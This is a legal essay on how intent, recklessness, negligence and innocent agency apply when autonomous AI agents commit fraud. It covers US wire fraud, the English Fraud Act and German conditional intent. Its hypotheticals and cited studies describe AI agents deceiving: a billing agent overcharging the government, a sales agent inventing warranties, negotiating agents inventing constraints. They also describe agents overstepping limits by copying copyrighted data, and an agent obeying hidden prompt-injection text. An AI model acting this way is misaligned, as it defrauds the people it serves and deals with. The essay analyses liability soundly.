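# Intent, negligence and strict liability: charging people for fraud and other harms committed by automated systems

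## Fault in criminal law: intention, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Fraud is difficult to charge when software commits it while working for a person or company, because most fraud offences require proof that a person meant to deceive or knew of the deception. An autonomous agent (software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps, including what it says to people) can deceive customers when nobody meant it to. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, describe an imaginary hospital that hands its billing to such an agent, with instructions to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After some months the agent determines that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts to assign billing codes that make the government overpay. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but on these facts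 no person committed it "knowingly" or "willfully", and at worst somebody was careless.

The hospital here is the deployer, the person or firm that uses an automated system for its own ends. The developer is whoever built or trained the system. The charges a prosecutor can bring against a deployer depend heavily on what the deployer intended, knew, risked or overlooked, and lawyers rank these levels of fault on a fairly settled scale.

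### Conduct and fault

A crime normally has two parts, and the prosecution must prove both. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. The fault element (*mens rea*, often called *scienter* in American writing) is the state of mind, or the degree of carelessness, that the offence requires. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another diner's umbrella, thinking it is their own, meets the conduct element of theft but not the fault element.

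Failures to act are harder to punish than actions. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for the American states, a person can be liable for merely failing to act only if the definition of the offence expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act.

The usual reason for requiring fault is the severity of what follows a conviction. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, explains that society reserves prison mostly for people who acted deliberately, and a textbook chapter from CILEx Law School (2019) makes this point most strongly about serious crimes. A buyer who pays for a false promise loses money whether the seller lied or made a mistake, but can often recover it in a civil court without proving that anyone committed a crime. Punishment needs a reason beyond the victim's loss, and fault usually provides it, which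 is why courts presume that a crime requires fault even where the statute doesn't mention it.

### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Code in 1962. The Code has no legal force of its own, but Lehman and Phelps, in *Model Penal Code*, credit it with influencing a large majority of states to change their laws. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), its provisions on fault have had the most influence. The *New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) repeat those provisions almost word for word. Other states vary them. For example, the definition of knowledge in an Oregon Department of Justice document (2025) covers conduct and circumstances but not results.

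Section 2.02 has four levels. Suppose that a landlord burns down a building he owns, and a tenant dies in the fire.

A man who sets fire to a house and kills a woman inside acts with purpose as to her death if killing her was his "conscious object". He acts with knowledge if he wanted only the insurance money but was aware that she was asleep behind a locked door and that her death was "practically certain". If he knew only that she sometimes stayed the night, and lit the fire anyway, he is reckless, because he "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If it never occurred to him that anyone lived there, despite a light in the window and a name on the bell, he is at most negligent, meaning that he "should be aware" of the risk but was not.

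Recklessness and negligence require the same level of risk, which must be substantial and unjustifiable. In both, the landlord's behaviour must also be a "gross deviation" from an acceptable standard. The difference is that recklessness requires him to have noticed the risk. The CILEx chapter describes negligence as "more of a non-state of mind", which is about right and explains why some lawyers are uneasy about punishing it at all.

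The Code also separates results from circumstances, the facts surrounding the conduct. If a seller promises a warranty that doesn't exist, the buyer's payment is a result and the warranty's absence is a circumstance. A person knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. Awareness of a "high probability" that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not.

Under the Code, proof of a higher level of fault always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs to show recklessness can succeed by proving purpose. Where a statute names no fault level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only if the legislature has specified it.

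A difference of one level of fault can greatly change a sentence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a man convicted of illegal gun possession faced a mandatory 15 years in prison if three of his earlier crimes counted as violent felonies. The Court held that a crime requiring only recklessness does not count. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion used the Model Penal Code's definitions. According to the American Law Institute's summary (2021), she reasoned that recklessness and negligence are less culpable than purpose and knowledge because they involve insufficient concern with a risk.

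Strict liability ranks below negligence and requires no proof of fault for at least one part of the offence. For example, a driver with a broken speedometer is still guilty of speeding. The Code calls this absolute liability and allows it only for "violations", its lowest class of offence, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

### Different fault for different elements

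The words "at least one part" in that definition matter because fault is assessed separately for each element of an offence. Section 2.02 requires some level of fault "with respect to each material element", but the level can differ between elements. If a statute uses a single fault word without specifying which elements it governs, the Code applies that word to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears.

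The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the official guidance for English judges on directing juries, gives an example of arson in which the defendant deliberately started a fire and was reckless about whether it would endanger life. The jury first asks whether he started the fire on purpose. It then asks whether he realised the fire risked someone's life, and whether taking that risk was unreasonable. If the answer to either of the last two questions is no, he is guilty only of simple arson. The prosecution need not show that anyone was in danger, because this element depends on what he foresaw. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* advises prosecutors to charge intending to endanger life and being reckless about it as separate counts, so that the judge knows what the jury found before sentencing.

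Fraud offences likewise separate what the defendant must have known about the falsehood from what the defendant wanted to gain by it.

### English law: virtual certainty and unreasonable risk

England and Wales have no general criminal code, and judges there try not to define intention for juries. When they must, they use the basic definition that a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, however slim the chance of success.

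Intention is harder to establish when the defendant was not aiming to cause harm. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the boy died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious harm. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter because the judge had blurred intention with recklessness, which covers foresight of a substantial risk. To find intention without purpose, a jury must be sure that serious harm was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

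Lord Steyn conceded that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may escape a murder conviction under the test, though not one for manslaughter. He also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law. The Judicial College nonetheless treats the test as one that appears to apply generally. In effect, English law treats much of what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge of a result as intention, although an English jury that finds the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain must still decide whether to find intention.

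In English criminal law, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. This test comes from *R v G* (2003), in which two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and the fire spread. The House of Lords abandoned the test from an earlier case, *Caldwell*, which had allowed courts to convict people who gave no thought to an obvious risk. According to the case summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought it neither moral nor just to convict anyone, "least of all a child", for failing to foresee what somebody else would have foreseen.

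This is wider than the American definition in one respect: it doesn't require a "substantial" risk or a "gross deviation", so a small risk is enough if there was no good reason to run it. A defendant who pushes the risk out of mind can still be reckless, but must have been aware of it first. English law uses gross negligence, chiefly in manslaughter, to cover defendants who never thought of the risk. The jury then has to decide whether the defendant's carelessness was bad enough to be criminal.

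### Dolus eventualis in civil-law systems

Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, explain that German law recognises intent and negligence with nothing in between, and that only intentional conduct is criminal unless a provision expressly includes negligence. Intent is broader in German law than the English word suggests. It covers aiming at a result, foreseeing it as almost certain, and *dolus eventualis* (conditional intent), in which the offender seriously considers that the result may follow, resigns himself to it and carries on. An offender who sees the same possibility but reasonably trusts that it won't happen is only consciously negligent.

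The best-known recent test was a street race on Berlin's Kurfürstendamm in 2016. Two men raced through red lights, and one of them, driving at least 160 km/h where the limit was 50, killed a driver who had a green light. The regional court convicted both of murder. Supporters of the verdict compared the race to Russian roulette, since the drivers could not see into the crossing and left the outcome to chance. Critics replied that a man who races to win expects to reach the finish, and that if he had accepted a fatal crash, he must also have accepted his own death.

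DW reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld one driver's murder conviction on the basis of conditional intent and ordered a retrial for the other. In *2 BvR 1404/20* (2022), Germany's constitutional court rejected a challenge to the conviction. The danger of the driving was only evidence of what the driver had accepted, and the judges had to weigh it with all the other circumstances.

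Davaanyam and colleagues point out that both kinds of driver would be reckless under the Model Penal Code, because the American definition does not depend on how the offender felt about the risk. This makes proof easier. Some German scholars want a similar middle category, and researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law are exploring one in the *Rücksichtslosigkeit* project. An American prosecutor who proves only that a deployer saw warning signs and went ahead has proved recklessness, which is not enough for many fraud offences, whereas a German prosecutor who can also prove acceptance has proved a form of intent.

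### Criminal and civil negligence

Negligence is both a civil wrong and a criminal fault element, but criminal negligence requires a worse failure. A person who sues for damages has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Criminal negligence is failing to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, when that failure is gross enough to deserve punishment.

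The standard of proof differs too. A civil claimant usually has to show only that the defendant was more likely than not careless. A prosecutor must prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt or, as English judges put it, make the jury "sure". McKeown, Keane and Stares, in *Are you sure?*, report survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", a higher standard than the law sets.

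A deployer could therefore have to pay damages for poor testing but not be guilty of a crime on the same evidence. For many serious offences, including the health care fraud offence in the hospital example, no degree of negligence is enough to convict. Peterson and Nolette expect that this may lead enforcement agencies to turn to civil statutes, some of which allow double or triple damages.

### The phone shop and its five owners

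An invented case can test all of this. A shop sells phones through an autonomous sales agent instructed to maximise revenue. In 60 days the agent makes 10,000 sales at $300 each, and in 400 of them it promises the buyer a warranty that does not exist. The deceived buyers paid $120,000 in total but lost less than that, because they did get their phones. The case has five versions, which differ only in the owner, who is the deployer.

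| Owner | What the owner did | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A | Told the agent to lie | Is a lie that software tells on instruction the owner's own lie? |
| B | Read transcripts of the lies on day 10 and left the agent running | Does letting known lies continue amount to intending them? |
| C | Saw the agent lie in 4 of 100 test sales and launched it | Did C run a risk, or know what would happen? |
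| D | Never tested or monitored the agent | When is failing to look bad enough to be a crime? |
| E | Tested and monitored with care and still missed the lies | Can any offence reach an owner who was careful? |

A never spoke to a buyer and could not have said which buyers would hear the lie. The date on which B read the transcripts matters. If the agent lied at a steady rate, it told about 67 of the 400 lies before that date and about 333 after it, and the later buyers paid about $100,000.

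C is the hardest to place on the scale of fault. The test results suggested a 4% chance of a lie in any single sale, which seems like a risk rather than a certainty. Over 10,000 sales, though, some lies were practically certain, and even at a quarter of the tested rate there would have been about 100. Whether C foresaw a possibility or a practical certainty depends on whether one considers a single sale or all of them.

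The danger may never have occurred to D, or D may have suspected it and preferred not to find out. The two cases look the same from outside, so a prosecutor would need messages or witnesses to tell them apart.

If the agent lied in 4% of sales, a random sample of 100 sales would miss every lie less than 2% of the time. So if E checked carefully and found nothing, that suggests the agent behaved differently during E's tests, or the lies were concentrated in a kind of sale that E didn't check. E's care is assumed to be genuine in this case, but a real prosecutor would want to see the test records before accepting that.

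## Whose act it is when an automated system lies to someone

None of the phone shop's five owners spoke to a buyer. The agent made all 400 false promises, so a prosecutor needs a legal reason to treat those promises as an owner's act before asking what that owner knew or wanted.

The agent cannot be the defendant. Federal criminal law applies to a "person" or "whoever", and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the statutory definition of those words includes companies and other associations. It doesn't include software, which in law is property. That leaves the developer, the deployer and the user, meaning the person who talks to the system or gives it tasks. In the phone shop, the users are the buyers, who are also the victims. With a general-purpose chatbot, the user may be the one who wants the crime committed. One firm can have two roles, for example if it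 builds a model and runs its own shop with it.

### Innocent agency

Courts dealt with a similar problem long before software existed. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder. The boy was too young to be guilty of anything, so the law treated him as her instrument, and it made no difference that the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

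Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. The intermediary is typically a child, a person with a severe mental illness, or someone unaware of the crime, such as a courier carrying a sealed parcel.

Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code makes a person accountable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the forbidden conduct, if the one causing it has the fault the offence requires. Under the federal rule, 18 USC 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if they did it themselves is punishable as a principal, meaning as an offender in their own right (United States Code, *Principals*, 2011). The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that courts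 read "willfully" as part of a requirement that the defendant both purposely cause someone else to carry out a necessary part of the offence and have whatever intent the offence itself requires.

Innocent agency therefore attributes the intermediary's conduct to the person behind it, but it doesn't establish that the person was at fault. Owner A, who told the agent to lie, satisfies both halves of the federal test, while Owner E, who wanted honest sales, satisfies neither.

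### Whether software can be the innocent "person"

The Code's wording is hard to apply to software. Its definitions, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, extend "person" to human beings and, where relevant, to corporations and unincorporated associations. They define an "act" as a "bodily movement", and a program has no body. State versions have the same problem. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person* covers "anyone" who took part but is not guilty because some factor rules out the necessary mental state. "Anyone" presumably means a human being, though the rest of the description would fit an AI agent rather well. The model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Defendant's Responsibility For Act Of Another* (2016) refers to a defendant who causes "another person" to perform a criminal act.

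The federal rule fits better because it requires only that the defendant caused an act to be done, and doesn't mention an intermediary. The official note to the section refers to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and an instrumentality can be a thing.

The gap in the state rules probably matters less than it seems. If software is not a person, it is a tool, and the law needs no special doctrine to hold people responsible for what they do with tools. A swindler who posts a fraudulent letter commits the fraud personally, although a postal worker delivers it. Likewise, A's instruction to the agent is A's own voluntary act. German law reaches the same result through section 25 of the Criminal Code, which covers a person who commits an offence personally or "through another". Because "another" means another human being, someone who uses a machine counts as having committed the offence personally.

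The comparison with a letter is weaker when the software composes the lie. A letter contains only what its author wrote, whereas the agent decides which buyers to deceive and what to tell them. Mukherjee and Chang still call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent, since it can act independently but cannot have a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay are more cautious in *The Phantom Agent*, where their example of an innocent agent is a "less capable/non-agentic AI". Mukherjee and Chang seem to be right, at least about owner A. The five-year-old in *Michael* also acted on his own initiative, but he was an innocent agent because he could not be guilty, regardless of how much he decided for himself.

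### Unexpected choices and outside interference

A prosecutor also has to show that the owner caused what the agent did. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code first requires that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. All five owners' conduct meets this requirement, because the agent would have told no lies if they had not launched it.

The next test depends on the fault that the offence requires. If it requires purpose or knowledge, the result must be one that the defendant intended or contemplated, or at least involve the same kind of harm and not be "too remote or accidental". If it requires recklessness or negligence, the result is compared with the risk that the defendant noticed or should have noticed.

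If A tells the agent to invent a warranty and it invents a free repair service instead, A has still caused the same kind of harm, since buyers pay because of a false promise. If the agent copied the buyers' card numbers and sold them, the harm would be of a different kind, and A's instruction would probably not be enough to hold A responsible for it. Owner C's case is simpler, because C saw false warranties in the test sales and so knew of exactly this risk in real sales.

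In English law, an informed adult's free choice can break the chain of causation, because adults are responsible for their own decisions. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the victim was an informed adult who had chosen freely. This reasoning does not help an owner who argues that the agent's own decision broke the chain, because software is not responsible for anything. Mukherjee and Chang argue similarly in civil law that if a developer builds a system with a known tendency to do harm, the harm is that risk coming true and not an intervening cause.

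If an outsider manipulates the agent and the owner had no reason to expect it, the owner has a good argument that the outsider caused the lies. Suppose a rival hides text on a product page instructing any AI that reads it to promise a lifetime warranty, and the shop's agent obeys (security researchers call this prompt injection). The rival has made a free and informed choice and has used the shop's agent as an instrument. Mukherjee and Chang would accept a similar defence for a developer whose reasonable safeguards a user deliberately defeats, although they add that manufacturers must design against foreseeable misuse. An owner who knew about the hidden text and did nothing would have a weaker defence under the Model Penal Code, where the question is which risks the owner was aware of. English law might treat that owner more leniently because it gives weight to the rival's free choice.

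Owner B learned of the lies only after the launch and then left the agent running. That looks like a failure to act, so a prosecutor may have to show that B had a duty to act. The prosecutor could argue instead that B was still acting, for example by taking orders and collecting the money. *R v Miller* (1983) could also supply the duty. In that case, a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because a person who discovers that they have accidentally created a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it. A court would have to extend *Miller* from fire to false promises, but the facts are not very different.

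### The art bot that bought drugs

Software has already bought illegal goods that nobody specifically instructed it to buy. In 2014 the Swiss-based art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a bot called Random Darknet Shopper and gave it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on a randomly chosen item from Agora, a hidden online market. The sellers mailed the goods to a gallery in St. Gallen, which displayed them. The purchases included fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

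The St. Gallen prosecutor seized the work in January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed. About three months later the artists got everything back except the pills, which the authorities destroyed, and the prosecutor dropped the case. According to the artists, the prosecutor accepted in the order closing the case that possessing the pills was a reasonable way to provoke public debate, and that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified showing the pills despite a small risk to others.

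So the artists escaped because their project was art, and their account of the order does not suggest that the bot's random choice helped them. Randomness would have been a poor defence anyway, because they had sent the bot to a market known for selling drugs, where it was likely to buy some sooner or later. One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, told the *Guardian* at the time that they were responsible for everything the bot did because they had run the code. A phone shop owner would have no artistic purpose to offer as a defence.

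### Why accomplice liability fits badly

Federal law punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence as severely as the person who commits it. The Congressional Research Service explains that this rule needs two guilty parties, a primary offender and an accomplice. Prosecutors don't have to name or convict the primary offender, but somebody must have committed the crime. An AI agent has no guilty mind, so if it is the only candidate for primary offender, there is no crime for its owner to have aided.

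The usual rules of accomplice liability apply between people. If a developer adjusted the sales agent to lie more convincingly for A, A would be the primary offender and the developer might be an accomplice. Knowing about A's plans would not be enough to make the developer an accomplice. Just Security explains that an accomplice must take some step to further the crime and want it to succeed, and compares two prosecutions to show how demanding these requirements are.

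Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more. The charge was not aiding and abetting, but it required a similar intent. FedEx, by contrast, carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

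A developer who sells one standard sales agent to hundreds of shops looks much more like FedEx. The Justice Department's public position is consistent with this. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

### Utah's provision on generative AI

Under section 76-2-107, in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be found guilty of an offence if they commit it "with the aid of a generative artificial intelligence". The same applies if they "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense". This rule, written in 2024, does not depend on software being a person. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) reported that it would take effect on 1 May 2024.

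The part about aid probably changes nothing, since someone who commits a crime with a tool, such as a burglar with a crowbar, is already guilty of it. The part about prompting is more useful because it covers cases in which the AI carries out all the conduct. Its wording is odd because software without a guilty mind cannot "commit" most offences. The sensible reading is that the AI performs the act and the human supplies the fault.

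It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to "otherwise causes", or whether the rule could cover an owner who caused the offence by carelessness. Either way, a Utah prosecutor who charged C, D or E with fraud would have to prove the intent that the fraud statute requires, because the same part of the Utah Code provides that nobody is guilty of an offence without the mental state it requires, unless it is an offence of strict liability.

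The neighbouring section, on crimes committed using drones, applies only if the drone was under the defendant's control at the time. The AI section has no such condition, which helps prosecutors because no deployer controls an autonomous agent sentence by sentence.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which created the provision, also made it no defence to a breach of the state's consumer protection laws that generative AI "made the violative statement". That section remained in its original form only until May 2025, according to the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Another 2024 Utah act allows a sentencing judge to treat the knowing use of AI in a crime as an aggravating factor. Florida also has a proposal on AI that aids crime.

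### Charging the software itself

Some scholars have asked whether the law should change so that the system itself could be an offender. The best-known proposal is by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who set out three models of liability in 2010. One is innocent agency, which treats the AI as an instrument. Another would hold a programmer or user liable for an offence they did not intend if it was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. The most controversial is direct liability, under which an AI is guilty if it meets the conduct and fault elements of an offence. Hallevy argues that criminal law requires particular mental functions, such as taking in facts and acting towards a goal, and that software may perform these without feelings or a conscience. He also suggested equivalents for human punishments, such as deleting the system instead of execution and switching it off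 for a period instead of prison.

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, who discuss the Swiss art bot in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2019), distinguish between performing the forbidden act, having the matching state of mind, and having the mental capacities that responsibility requires. This usefully corrects Hallevy. The phone shop's agent plainly makes false statements, and one could loosely say it does so to sell phones. It is much harder to show that the agent understands what a criminal prohibition is and could have been guided by one. Criminal law excuses young children, even when they act deliberately, roughly because they lack those capacities.

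Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the idea of punishing AI more seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that it is not incoherent, since the law already punishes corporations, and that it might have some value in what they call "Hard AI Crimes", where no human is sufficiently at fault. They still oppose it, because it would mean giving AI some form of legal personhood, and they think more modest changes to the law on human responsibility would bring most of the same benefits. They suggest, for example, designating a responsible person for an AI system in advance.

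Gervais and Nay reject direct liability because a system cannot be "punished, deterred, or shamed", and any financial penalty would fall on its developer or deployer anyway. Mukherjee and Chang mainly worry that an AI "person" would shield the people behind it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but the EU's own advisory bodies opposed the idea, partly for this reason. Their objection seems right in the phone shop example. If a court convicted the agent and ordered its deletion, owner A could install another copy the same afternoon, so stopping A would require charging A.

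### Dividing responsibility among people

Gervais and Nay want courts to consider an AI system's apparent purposes without treating the system as a person. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what was in somebody's head, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore decide whether a system's conduct should count as somebody's intentional conduct without deciding whether the system has legal status.

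For the second question they propose five factors: how autonomous the system is, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. They then assign responsibility to people according to what each person controlled. Developers choose the architecture, training data and objectives, deployers choose the setting and safeguards, and users decide how far to rely on the output.

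They support this with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the test environment repeatedly broke things, for example by corrupting files. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. This is fairly weak evidence of anything like intent, since the agent was meant to stick to its assigned task. The other experiment is closer to the phone shop. Two agents negotiated a software licence with only broad instructions, and they used deception to get better terms, including by inventing constraints. A deployer who knows of such results will find it harder to say that they couldn't have imagined a sales agent lying.

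Even so, the five factors cannot make a careful owner guilty of fraud, and Gervais and Nay don't intend them to. They accept that conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one. In criminal cases they would look mainly at the decision to deploy the system and keep prosecution as a fallback. The factors are most useful for answering the excuse that "the AI did it".

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal focuses more on evidence. Under "Operational Agency", a court would examine three observable traits of a system: the goals built into it as evidence of what people intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. The court would then draw a graph with the people, companies and AI systems as points and their influence on each other as arrows, each weighted heavy, moderate or light.

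Mukherjee and Chang's worked example is a system called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other bots that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They suppose that the developer rewarded the system for collecting data quickly, that internal tests had revealed the copying, and that the system's logs contained warnings about it. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy and the innocent user's is light. If the user had told the system to get around a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

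This is a sensible way to organise a complicated file, but the example assumes very convenient evidence, and the weights are still matters of judgement. The five real disputes that Mukherjee and Chang analyse, which include a robotaxi accident and alleged rent-fixing by software, are not criminal prosecutions either. This matters most for foresight, because they would treat developers as having "constructive knowledge" of any risk their own system flagged, meaning knowledge that the law assigns to people because they ought to have had it. Most fraud offences require actual knowledge. If the phone shop's logs were full of warnings about false warranties, they would help to convict an owner who had read them. Owner D never looked, so the logs would prove only that D could have found the warnings.

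## Proving that the deployer intended to defraud

A federal prosecutor would probably start by charging the phone shop's owner with wire fraud, which covers almost any plan to get money by lying over a phone line or the internet. Hacking offences don't apply because the agent broke into no computers. *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who, "having devised or intending to devise" a scheme to defraud, sends a communication by wire to carry it out or causes one to be sent. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. In England and Wales, the obvious charge is fraud by false representation, which has a maximum sentence of ten years. Both offences depend on the owner's own state of mind.

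### The elements of wire fraud

The Sixth Circuit's *Fraud Offenses* contains model jury instructions that federal judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee can use. For wire fraud, the prosecution must prove a scheme to defraud someone of money or property, a material falsehood, intent to defraud, and the use of wires to further the scheme.

A scheme is any plan or course of action by which someone intends to take another person's money or property by false pretences. The defendant must have devised it, intended to devise it or knowingly taken part in it. The plan doesn't have to work, and a jury can convict even if nobody relied on the lie. This element is harder to prove when an autonomous agent is involved, because the agent may have come up with the plan. An owner who never learned of the plan has neither devised it nor knowingly taken part in it.

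A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence a person of ordinary prudence. Half-truths count, and so does knowingly hiding an important fact. Ordinary sales talk, such as calling a phone the best on the market, usually doesn't.

Intent to defraud means intending to deceive someone in order to deprive them of money or property. Both elements are required, which excludes a prankster who tells a stranger a false story without trying to take anything, and a shop that openly charges double. Since the crime doesn't require the fraud to succeed, intent is the main thing that separates criminals from everyone else. The Department of Justice's *Intent to Defraud*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, quotes a 1979 appeal ruling to this effect. Some courts also accept reckless indifference to whether a statement is true, which matters more for owners who saw warning signs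 than for those who gave orders.

The use of wires is the easiest element to prove. A defendant causes a transmission if they know that one will follow in the ordinary course of business, or could reasonably foresee it. Anyone who sets up an online sales agent can foresee that it will send messages. The communication must cross state or national borders, but according to *Mail and wire fraud*, a law-journal survey, internet messages meet this requirement even without proof that they passed through a server in another state. Each transmission can be a separate count, so 400 false promises could in theory produce 400 counts, though prosecutors normally charge only a few.

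### Buyers who got what they paid for

The phone shop's buyers received their phones, and until recently that might have given the owner a defence in some parts of the United States. In the Supreme Court case *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a painting company won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required it to use a disadvantaged business for part of the work. Its project manager, Stamatios Kousisis, promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a qualifying firm, but that firm supplied no paint and only passed invoices along for a fee. The paintwork was fine, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Kousisis argued that this was not fraud because Pennsylvania had received the full value of what it paid for.

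The Court disagreed. A person who uses a material lie to draw someone into a deal can be guilty of wire fraud without wanting to leave them worse off, because money is still "obtained" when the victim gets something in return. But obtaining money or property must be an aim of the deception, not an "incidental byproduct".

As a result, some older guidance should be read with care. The Sixth Circuit's instructions, whose commentary dates from 2021, cite a case in which the court reversed a woman's fraud conviction because, although she had lied to drug distributors, she paid them full price. The Supreme Court listed that case among those on the side it rejected. The Department of Justice's *Proof of Fraudulent Intent*, from the same archived manual, quotes a 1994 ruling that deceit must come with "contemplated harm to the victim". After *Kousisis*, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the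 defendant contemplated a financial loss.

The Court left open how important a lie has to be. Kousisis's lawyers proposed asking whether a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or whether the defendant knew or should have known that the particular victim probably would. The government, surprisingly, argued for a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the "very essence" of the bargain. Justice Clarence Thomas seriously doubted that the supplier requirement met that test, since it was one of many obligations in contracts of more than a thousand pages.

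A warranty on a $300 phone easily passes the reasonable-person test. Under the stricter test, a defence lawyer could argue that buyers came for a phone and that the warranty was a minor extra. The prosecutors' best reply would be transcripts in which buyers hesitated, heard about the warranty and then paid.

### The good-faith defence

Good faith is a complete defence to wire fraud because it is inconsistent with intent to defraud. Under the Sixth Circuit's model jury instruction, a person who acts on an honestly held belief is not punishable merely because the belief turns out to be wrong, and "an honest error in management" is not a crime. The defendant doesn't have to prove good faith. If there is any evidence of it, the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to defraud.

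This describes Owner E, who honestly believed that the agent was telling buyers the truth.

The good-faith defence does not protect someone who sincerely believes in their business but knowingly lies to its customers. A judge can also tell the jury that believing the venture will eventually succeed is not enough. Even if Owner A hoped to buy real warranty cover once sales picked up, that hope would not help, because A knew that buyers were paying for cover that didn't yet exist.

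### Fraud by false representation in England and Wales

Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 applies to a person who dishonestly makes a false representation and intends, by making it, to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss. As with wire fraud, nobody has to believe the lie and the defendant doesn't have to profit.

A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or that it "might be". This knowledge is easier to prove than the intent to deceive that American law requires. A seller who tells a customer that a phone is waterproof, knowing that it might not be, has made a false representation if water ruins the phone. The seller must personally be aware of that possibility. In *R v Augunas* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that it is not enough that a reasonable person would have realised the statement might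 be untrue, although someone who deliberately ignores obvious doubts may count as knowing.

The words "might be" are of limited help with an autonomous agent, because they cover doubt about whether a statement is true. The phone shop's owners almost certainly knew that their shop had no warranty, but some of them didn't know that anyone was promising one.

Under the Act, submitting a false statement to a machine counts as making a representation, which covers a person who types a stolen card number into a website. The Act has no matching rule for statements that a machine makes to a person. This gap shouldn't matter for Owner A, since English law can treat the agent as A's tool or innocent agent.

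The prosecution must also prove dishonesty, and the modern test comes from a civil case about a card game. In 2012 Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a London casino by "edge-sorting". His companion pretended to be superstitious and persuaded the croupier to turn the valuable cards round, so that Ivey could recognise them by tiny differences in the pattern on their backs. The casino refused to pay, and Ivey sued. He sincerely believed that he had played skilfully and had not cheated.

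In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled against Ivey. It held that a court must first decide what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, and then whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. An earlier test, from *R v Ghosh* (1982), had also required the defendant to realise that ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest. Because *Ivey* was a civil case, it was uncertain whether criminal courts had to follow it. The Court of Appeal held that they did in *R v Barton* (2020), an appeal by a care home owner who had enriched himself at the expense of wealthy elderly residents.

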